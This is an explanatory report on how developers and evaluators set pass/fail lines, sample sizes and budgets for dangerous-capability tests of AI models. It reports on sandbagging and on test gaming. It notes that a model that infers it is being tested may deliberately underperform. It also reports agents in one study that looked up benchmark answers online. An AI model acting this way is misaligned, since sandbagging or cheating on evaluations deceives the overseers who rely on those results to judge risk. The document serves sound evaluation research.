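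European transport regulators use a stricter comparison. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. This rule prevents the risk of each new system from rising step by step, which can happen when each release is allowed to add "only a little" risk.

Raman and colleagues particularly oppose a developer using its previous open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, to justify releasing another. The developer cannot withdraw either model, so each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

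### Relying on judgement without a number

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning versions of Claude for Anthropic. They wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but they had no score to compare with a threshold. For Claude Opus 4, they noted substantially more risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also found that the model's critical errors would have stopped many attackers.

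Specialists can recognise that one error would ruin an entire plan, whereas in a percentage score it may count as one wrong answer among many. But "meaningfully" is as vague in a specialist's report as it is in a company's framework, so two teams could read the same conversations and disagree without either breaking a rule.

Anthropic's cyber evaluations had the same weakness even though they produced many scores. Its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran and two of four challenges involving whole networks. Anthropic concluded that the model did not have catastrophically risky capabilities, but it didn't state how many more solutions would have changed that conclusion.

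Developers can also rely on judgement when a numerical threshold no longer gives a clear answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a capability threshold for AI research. To cross that threshold, a model must be able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none believed it could do this. Anthropic also expected the model to have trouble collaborating and staying on course over several weeks, and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

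This conclusion is consistent with the purpose of a rule-out line, since a score above the line does not establish that the capability is present. Short benchmark tasks are also poor evidence of whether a model can do weeks of work. However, the people surveyed worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and the question was so demanding that someone who thought the model could do nearly all of a junior researcher's job would still have to answer no.

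Developers can set a pass/fail rule for people's judgements before collecting them. In its survey for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would conclude that the model lacked the capability if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its boost to productivity was below threefold. All four people who answered the question about replacement said no. Anthropic expected to change the survey and its thresholds, but readers could at least see what sort of answers would have affected its conclusion.

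### What the Claude Opus 4 lines rest on

The table below sets out the main numerical lines in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 and the reasons it gave for them.

| Test | Line | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning a biological weapon | Acceptable at uplift of 2.8 times or less; significant risk at 5 times or more | A threat analysis, unpublished |
| Long virology tasks | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | None |
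| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Average score of expert virologists |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | A comparison with experts in 2024; no reason for requiring 80% |
| 42 difficult software tasks | More than 50% solved, averaged over ten runs | The capability threshold refers to a majority of such tasks |
| Writing a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file | 20% of attempts succeed | None |
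| Second set of AI research tasks | Weighted score of 0.6 | Anthropic's judgement, which it calls conservative |
| Staff survey | Half of participants; threefold productivity | None |

Anthropic traces only the planning trial's lines to an estimate of harm, and it does not give the estimate. The 50% line for software tasks follows from the wording of the capability threshold, but that wording was also a choice. The expert lines are based on people's measured scores, which do not show at what point a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the other figures, but without knowing them, an outsider cannot tell why the virology lines are at 50% and 80% rather than, say, 40% and 70%.

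A line also means little without the rule for counting attempts. For one of the virology tasks, Anthropic reported a measure called pass@5, which normally means that a model gets credit if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected score is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 13%, and 80% when *p* is about 28%. A model that fails roughly seven attempts in eight would therefore be at the rule-out line. Someone who assumed the 50% referred to single attempts would think the line was much more lenient than it is.

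Evaluators should count the best attempt only if an attacker could recognise it. A hacker usually knows when he has broken in and can discard his failures, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to report results on cyber challenges based on 30 attempts. On the creative biology questions, Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't verify which answer was right. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average on those questions, but 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each.

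### Figures from other developers

Other companies publish fewer numbers, and none of the cyber figures Jackson and colleagues found is a score on a particular test. In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI proposed that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations. Version 2, published in 2025, dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level for "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" but gives no number.

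OpenAI's old figure came closest to being testable, because evaluators could time people with and without the model. But they would still have had to decide what to time. If an operation takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code, a model that writes all the code instantly cuts the total to six hours and makes the operator about 1.7 times as fast. The model would fall below the line if evaluators timed the whole operation, but far above it if they timed only the coding.

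xAI's figures describe harm. Its 2025 framework, as Jackson and colleagues report, defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. This gives the severity in a risk threshold but not the probability. An evaluator would need to know how likely such an event may become before xAI has to act, and then work back to a capability and a test. For cyber misuse, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing requests and planned to publish further thresholds later.

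Anthropic's current criterion for AI research doesn't come from a test either. The criterion is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, due in large part to automation. It has an advantage over a set of tasks because it concerns the acceleration itself, whereas models may master the tasks without speeding up research at all. But it requires a measure of progress, a normal pace for comparison and a way to separate automation from other causes.

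Suppose a hypothetical index of AI progress used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. More computing power and staff would have raised the pace to 14 without automation, so automation accounts for the other 6 points. Anthropic could reasonably say that automation caused a large part of the increase. A critic could reply that automation alone would have raised the pace only to 16, well short of a doubling.

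Evaluators would also have to decide how long the faster pace must last before it counts as sustained. Over three months, the difference between 10 and 20 points a year is only 2.5 points, and a single strong release could account for that. If they wait for a full year of data, the acceleration will have been under way for a year before anyone acts on it. Anthropic can avoid this delay because its criterion includes a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. The decision then depends on a forecast, which people may disagree about.

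### Two lines and a safety margin

A developer that sets two lines also needs a rule for risks that fall between them. In many industries, as Koessler and colleagues explain, a company must reduce these risks until the cost of reducing them further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Anthropic required additional evaluation when a model scored between 50% and 80% on its virology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other. Anthropic noted that it remained below the 80% rule-in threshold and, after considering its other tests, released it with the ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Other evidence contributed to both decisions, so the scores alone don't show how much the two thresholds influenced them.

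The rule-out line should be lower than the score at which the danger begins, to leave a margin for weak elicitation and for prompts and tools that improve before the next evaluation. Raman and colleagues want the margin to also account for AI becoming cheaper and more widely available, and for people becoming more skilled at using it.

The invented company can now replace the provisional lines of 5% and 20% that it sketched before building its networks. Every figure in the calculation is invented. Its capability threshold is a 10% success rate against real companies. Nobody guards the simulated networks, and the analysts estimate that real security staff would stop two-thirds of the intrusions that succeed there. A model that succeeds in 10% of real attempts should therefore score

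10% ÷ 1/3 = 30%

on the simulated networks, and the company sets its line of concern at 30% of tasks. It counts one attempt at each task, because its estimate of harm is also based on single break-in attempts.

For the rule-out line, the engineers estimate that a determined criminal could already get 1.25 times as many successes out of the model as they do. The company will repeat the evaluation in six months, and they expect better tools to multiply the success rate by another 1.2 in that time. The highest score that stays within the limit until then is

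30% ÷ (1.25 × 1.2) = 20%.

The company treats a score of 20% or less as acceptable and a score of 30% or more as cause for concern, with a middle zone in between. Multiplying by 1.5 to get the upper threshold works only for fairly low scores, since a model that already succeeds 80% of the time cannot improve by half.

The rule-out line depends heavily on the estimate for elicitation. If criminals could get 1.5 times as many successes as the engineers, the line would fall to about 17%. Testing every three months would help much less, raising the line only to about 22% if the tools improve steadily and multiply the success rate by about 1.1 between tests. The company would probably learn more by spending the money on better elicitation.

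Safety margins can also build up unintentionally. Suppose the analysts had doubled their estimate of 20 extra break-in attempts a year to be safe. The tolerable success rate against real companies would then have been 5%, the line of concern 15%, and the rule-out line 10%. Someone who saw only the 10% might lower it again, not knowing that it already included two margins. To prevent this, the company should record each safety margin separately and keep the basic estimates as realistic as it can.

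Because any measured score is uncertain, the company must also decide which number to compare with its thresholds. Raman and colleagues suggest using either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the model scores 18% and the interval runs from 14% to 23%, the average is acceptable but the upper end isn't. When the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend running the evaluation again with a larger sample.

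## How many trials it takes to tell a pass from a fail

Before the first attempt, evaluators can calculate how many trials they need. To do this, they have to choose two success rates they want to tell apart and decide how often they can accept a wrong conclusion.

For the invented company, the two rates are 20% (its rule-out line) and 30% (its line of concern). The model's true success rate is the share of tasks it would solve if it were given an endless supply of tasks like those in the test. The company sees only the score on a limited number of tasks, and chance can move that score several points above or below the true rate.

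### Separating two success rates

The acceptable rate is p₀, the worrying rate is p₁, and the number of tasks is n. The model attempts each task once, and its result on one task doesn't affect its result on another. If its true rate is p, its scores scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) and roughly follow a normal distribution unless n is small.

The evaluators choose a cut-off between p₀ and p₁. They want a model at p₀ to land above it with probability a (a false alarm), which puts the cut-off at

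p₀ + z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here z_a is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed result exceeds with probability a. It is 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. They also want a model at p₁ to land below the cut-off with probability b (a miss), which puts it at

p₁ − z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n),

where z_b is the same quantity for b. The smallest sufficient n is the one at which the two positions coincide. Setting them equal and solving for n gives

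n = [z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

With a 5% risk of each error, telling 20% from 50% takes

(1.645 × 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.5)² / 0.3² ≈ 24.4,

or 25 tasks. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 200.

| Acceptable rate | Worrying rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25 |
| 20% | 40% | 54 |
| 20% | 30% | 200 |
| 20% | 25% | 751 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for AI agents. Detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Those figures assume 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists.

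The formula is an approximation, so evaluators with few tasks should check it against exact binomial probabilities. With 25 tasks and a cut-off of nine successes, a model with a 20% success rate reaches the cut-off 4.7% of the time, and a model with a 50% success rate misses it 5.4% of the time. Both error rates are close enough to 5%.

With 200 tasks, a single cut-off for the invented company would fall at about 25%. But the company uses two lines with a middle zone between them, which changes the errors it makes. A model whose true rate is 30% would score 20% or less about once in a thousand evaluations, so the company would hardly ever clear it by mistake. The drawback is that the company would often reach no decision on a model whose true rate is exactly 20%. Such a model would score 20% or less only 54% of the time, and would otherwise almost always land in the middle zone.

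Accepting the same risk of both errors is also an odd choice for a company that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Cutting the risk of a miss to 1% while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the number of tasks needed from 200 to 298. If the company also lets the risk of a false alarm rise to 10%, it needs 250 tasks.

Comparing two models takes more tasks than comparing one model with a fixed line, since luck affects both scores. Distinguishing a model that succeeds on 20% of tasks from one that succeeds on 30% would take about 400 separate tasks for each. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this number, because both tend to fail the hard ones. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) lets evaluators specify how strongly the two models' results are correlated. Evaluators should be careful with error bars on small paired comparisons, because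 simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) showed that most methods of calculating an interval for the difference between paired yes/no scores become unreliable at small sample sizes.

### Models close to the line

Anthropic's threshold is 27 out of 33 questions on biological weapons. Under the binomial formula, a model that would match or beat the experts on exactly 80% of all questions of this type has a 50% probability of getting 27 or more in a sample of 33. If its true rate is 27/33, or about 82%, the probability is 61%.

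A model needs a true rate of about 90% to cross this threshold 95% of the time, and a rate of about two-thirds to stay below it 95% of the time. Between those rates, luck considerably affects the result. Luck would not have changed the verdict on Claude Opus 4, which scored 17, because a model with a true rate of 80% would score that low less than once in a thousand tests.

Evaluators can also end up with only a 50% chance of detecting a real difference if they consider just one of the two errors when choosing a sample size. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, gives an example. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars is 20% safer. If its developer considers only the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer, and wants 95% confidence, the test needs about 5 billion miles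 of driving. But a fleet that really is 20% safer would then demonstrate this only half the time. Raising that chance, called the test's power, to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles.

Errors also accumulate when a verdict depends on several tests. Anthropic required human-level performance on all four of its LAB-Bench task sets. If a dangerous model has a 95% chance of crossing each of four thresholds, and the results are independent, it crosses all four only 81% of the time. If crossing any one threshold is enough, false alarms accumulate instead. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *evalci* includes standard corrections that require stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many. These corrections help researchers avoid reporting spurious differences, but in a safety evaluation they also increase misses,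 so evaluators would need to add tasks to compensate.

### When the model never succeeds

Sometimes a model fails every attempt. Its score is zero, but its true success rate may not be. If that rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can therefore look for the highest p at which such a run still has a 5% probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

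If a model fails all n tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its true success rate, with 95% confidence. A model that fails all 200 of the company's tasks therefore probably has a true success rate below 1.5%. A single success would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 2.4%.

For a threshold as high as the company's, 14 failures in a row put the bound below 20%. Ruling out rare events takes many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to tests that send a model harmful requests and count its harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set, the bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would get this result 59% of the time.

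Kaur calculated how many prompts it takes to bring that probability below 5%.

| True rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed, with no harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 items. That is enough for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts but far too few for harms that occur once in ten thousand. Detecting an improvement is even harder, since evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model to show, with 80% power, that one model's harm rate is 0.5% when another's is 1%. Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates in these calculations are assumptions. She doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, as two medical statisticians set it out in 1983.

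### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem with software long before AI evaluators did. Aircraft regulators wanted flight-control systems to have a failure probability of about one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA asked how long it would take to confirm this by running the system and waiting for a failure. If the failure probability is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the average time to the first failure is 10 billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines running at once.

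They also considered whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the extrapolation implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question from the observer's beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of

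t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand faultless hours therefore justify even odds on a thousand more. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins. That belief may be reasonable if it has a scientific basis, but the test has contributed very little to it. Roughly the same applies to an AI model that has failed 200 tasks. If the evaluators knew nothing about it beforehand, the odds that it will also fail the next 200 are about even.

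Regulators need such low failure rates because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles, or two months. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need methods besides test driving to assess the risk of fatal crashes.

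### How much evidence a clean result must carry

The rule of three gives a bound but doesn't determine whether that bound is low enough to base a decision on. Kaur works that out from how serious each of the two errors would be and what the evaluators believed before the test.

She compares an elevated harm rate, p, with an acceptable one, which she usually sets at half of it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing no harm at the elevated rate divided by the probability of seeing none at the acceptable rate:

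[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Evaluators multiply their prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio to get their new odds. A ratio near 1 leaves their belief almost unchanged. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so prior odds of 1 to 1 fall only to 0.77 to 1.

Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. By the reasoning behind the invented company's earlier cut-off of 1 in 51, the developer does better to release only if the new odds are at most 1/L. The clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio no higher than

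τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. That requires 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

The invented company set L at 50. If it starts from its earlier 20% probability that the model is dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and

τ = 1 / (50 × 0.25) = 0.08.

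Concluding that a model's true success rate is 20% rather than 30% would take 19 failed tasks in a row, since (0.7/0.8)¹⁹ is just under 0.08. Concluding that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 5,000.

The same formula gives a limit below which no affordable clean result is informative enough. If N is the largest number of independent trials the evaluators can run, the lowest elevated rate they can address is approximately

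p_min = −ln τ / (N × ½),

where ½ is the proportional reduction between the elevated rate and the acceptable one. With 100,000 prompts and τ = 0.5, which asks only that the odds halve, the limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. With τ = 0.01, it is about 9 in 100,000. For any danger below the limit, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below it, because nobody has established how often models give such help. Her limit applies to fixed sets of prompts, and a procedure that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply can do better with far fewer trials.

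A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, evaluators would expect about five harmful answers from an unsafe model, and Kaur calculates that seeing none provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing exactly one. When the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, the single harmful answer provides more.

### What carries over to capability tests

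Kaur counts harmful answers and a capability evaluation counts completed tasks, but the same formulas work for both because they require only independent trials with a yes-or-no result. However, a model may give no harmful answers because it refuses, in which case the result reflects its willingness as well as its ability. In a capability test, evaluators reduce refusals first so that a failure is better evidence of inability.

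The rates that matter are usually much higher too. A developer with millions of users may worry about a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 conversations, but the company's threshold is a 30% success rate, and a clean result at that threshold takes few attempts. Each attempt at an agent task costs far more than a single prompt, though. If the company could afford 300 attempts and used the same τ of 0.08, its limit would be about 1.7%. It could learn little from a clean result about whether a model succeeds once in 500 attempts.

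More attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. Kaur argues that if a model infers it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, its answers all follow from that one strategy, which limits how much they can reveal, however many there are. A flaw in the test software that made every attempt fail would have a similar effect. If evaluators treated 500 such failures as independent trials, they would calculate a misleadingly low upper bound on the model's success rate.

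In specialist red-teaming, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. Another trial would mean starting over with a different operator or random seed. Three days of questioning by a single team may therefore teach evaluators a great deal but count as only one trial when they calculate a statistical bound.

### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

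The formulas in this section assume that trials are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by running the same task several times and counting every run as a separate trial. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the second success reveals little about how it would perform on other tasks.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

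Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same task are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at the same task have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the invented company built only 20 simulated networks and ran the model ten times on each. The 200 attempts would be enough to separate 20% from 30% if they were independent. But if ρ were 0.5 (another invented figure), the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective sample size about 36. More runs on the same networks would hardly help, because with a ρ of 0.5 the effective sample size for 20 networks can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. The company could instead run the model once on each of 200 networks, or twice on each of 150.

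New tasks can also be too similar to each other. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and Kaur shows that even weak similarity between them reduces the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. She warns that using the effective sample size in the binomial formulas is only a rule of thumb, and that a statistical model that includes the similarity directly is better. Similarity also makes an unbroken run of failures more likely, so the rule of three gives a bound that is too low.

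Most of these errors make results look more certain than they are. *evalci* warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error, and credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with quantifying the problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 similarly left its unit of counting unclear. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and nobody can calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

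Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's results vary on a given task, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses them this way. Its runs reduce the influence of luck on an agent's score, but they can't show how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

### When any success counts

When a task counts as passed if any of *k* attempts succeeds, as with the pass@5 scores discussed earlier, a single-attempt success rate of *p* becomes a pass rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This scoring changes both the threshold and the number of trials needed.

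A single-attempt rate of 20% becomes 67% when any of five attempts counts, and 30% becomes 83%. If the company switched to this kind of scoring without changing its thresholds, even an acceptable model would be far above them. The company would also learn less from each attempt, because a group with one success gets the same score as a group with five. Separating 67% from 83% with a 5% risk of each error takes 76 groups of five, or 380 attempts, compared with 200 when each attempt counts separately. Evaluators should therefore record the result of each attempt and calculate the any-of-*k* figure afterwards.

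Two models with the same average success rate can differ in how many tasks they solve at least once over repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 10%, but with ten attempts per task, the first would solve about 65% of the tasks at least once and the second would still solve 10%. To tell these models apart, evaluators need repeated attempts at the same tasks, even though these add little to an estimate of the average.

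Retries also make a result of zero successes less reassuring. Zero successes in 520 attempts put an upper bound of 0.57% on the single-attempt success rate, but at that rate an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that upper bound on the attacker's chance to 5%, evaluators would need about 5,840 attempts with no successes. In general, keeping to the 5% limit takes about 58 evaluation attempts for every attempt the attacker can make.

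### Three runs out of ten and six out of ten

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how little can be concluded from a few runs. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in six of ten.

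The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs and 26% to 88% for six in ten, so a true rate of 50% is compatible with either result. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly 37% of the time. AISI would need about 57 runs of each model to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one with a 5% risk of each kind of error.

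AISI also found that the newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier version had never completed it. This makes an improvement more plausible than the first simulation alone does, but its size remains very uncertain. The invented company couldn't tell whether the April result was above, below or between its lines, because the interval includes both 20% and 30%.

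In April, AISI called Mythos Preview the first model to solve "The Last Ones" from start to finish, meaning that it succeeded at least once in ten runs. One completed run is enough to show that the model can do it, but a comparison with other models depends on how many runs they had. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. AISI gave some older models only five runs with the full allowance of computation, and such a model would fail all five 59% of the time.

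Partial progress gives a little more information. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But ten runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

AISI uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete. It recalculated each estimate 1,000 times from random selections of both tasks and runs, so its error bars reflected the choice of tasks as well as luck within each one. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, this result would still be compatible with a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks, however many times AISI repeated the runs. "The Last Ones" is a single network, so a thousand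 runs would give a precise success rate for that network but leave the rate on others unknown.

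## What the trials cost

The invented company needs about 200 tasks to tell a 20% success rate from a 30% one. If people attempt the same tasks for comparison, the total cost is roughly

cost = tasks × (attempts × tokens × price + baseline hours × wage + grading) + task construction + elicitation.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them by the million. The formula uses the number of tokens in one attempt. Baseline hours are the time that skilled people spend on a task. The formula doesn't include calendar time, but a shortage of it can stop an evaluation that the budget would cover.

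### Running the model

Short agent tasks are cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Evaluators can't save money by switching to a cheaper model that does nearly as well, as a business can, because they have to test the model that may be dangerous, and the newest models are often expensive.

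Longer tasks cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, costs several hundred dollars. A related benchmark that includes images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive model. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents do AI research, reports that one full run costs over $300 in model fees plus about $360 for the graphics processor.

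In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 39 cyber tasks from Cybench and stopped any attempt that reached a spending cap, usually $2.10. For most models, all 117 attempts cost between $30 and $95 in total. These figures exclude the cost of servers and of analysts' time reviewing results.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than $2 each to test because they refused most of the work. Fable refused all 117 attempts and Sol refused 106. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so Fable scored 0% and Sol scored 9.4%. They warn that Fable's score reflects its filters and is not evidence that it lacks the ability. A version that refuses less would cost more to test because its attempts would run longer.

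### Paying people

Skilled human time can easily cost more than the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, collected for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the invented company's wage of $100 an hour, those hours would cost about $253,000. Nearly all of them went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, averaging about four and a half hours per attempt.

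Evaluators also pay for attempts they can't use. In the largest set of longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts, so each usable completion time required about 1.6 attempts. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up. The payment scheme encouraged giving up, since people could abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

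The measured difficulty of a task also depends on who attempts it. On a few real software problems from METR's work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor a day might take an insider an hour. Contractors are the better comparison here because the criminals in the company's scenario don't know the network they have broken into.

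People without special skills are much cheaper. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect legal limits on collecting data from websites, recruited 180 people online for $2,160, or $9 in pay and $3 in platform fees per person. The whole group cost less than three professionals would for one day at the company's wage, but it couldn't have shown how hard a break-in is for a professional. Laboratory trials with novices are harder to run than either because they need equipment and supervision.

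Some evaluations have no human baseline. For these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. They can support the explanation with estimates of the time or money the comparison would take.

### Grading

Software can grade many tasks at almost no cost. When answers are free text, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, and a cheap judge can distort the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap judge on a set of difficult academic questions and checked its grades against those of two stronger models. The cheap judge accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. In a test for dangerous knowledge, rejecting 12% of correct answers would make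 a model look safer than it is.

Someone also has to read the logs of what the models did. When Kapoor and colleagues used an AI model to search their logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one of their agent programs had leaked data from the test, so they discarded its results, although they had already spent a significant amount on the runs.

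### Building tasks and eliciting the model

Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week, and that the shared software they built cut this to hours. New tasks also need checking. At METR, someone completed each task at least once to confirm that it was possible, and most of these checks didn't count as baselines because staff did them or the conditions were different.

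Elicitation requires additional attempts. Evaluators who adjust their prompts and tools on the test tasks risk fitting them to those tasks, so they need a separate practice set. Suppose the company tries six versions of its agent program once on each of 20 practice networks, at $50 an attempt (invented figures). The attempts cost $6,000, and the engineers who write the six versions probably cost much more.

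### The time available

Running an agent benchmark one attempt at a time can take weeks. Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. An outside evaluator has less control over the schedule, because the developer decides when to hand over the model and when to release it. Deloitte's specialists, for example, spent three days on Claude Opus 4 and related versions. The developer may also supply a newer version partway through, as Anthropic did while AISI was testing Mythos Preview. Evaluators then have to repeat at least some of their tests.

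Suppose the company gives an outside team access two weeks before release, and the team plans 280 attempts of ten hours each (again, invented figures). The attempts would take 117 days if run one after another. If the team runs 20 at once, they take about six days, which leaves eight for elicitation beforehand and for reading the logs afterwards. If a software fault ruins the main run, the team barely has time to repeat it. The team can build the tasks and collect the human baselines before it receives the model, since neither requires access.

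### How the token budget changes the score

An evaluator can save money by lowering the inference budget, which is the amount of computation a model may use on one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied how much this changes the results. They tested six models on tasks from five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, one covering ten models and the other five. Allowing for overlap, the whole study includes 12 models.

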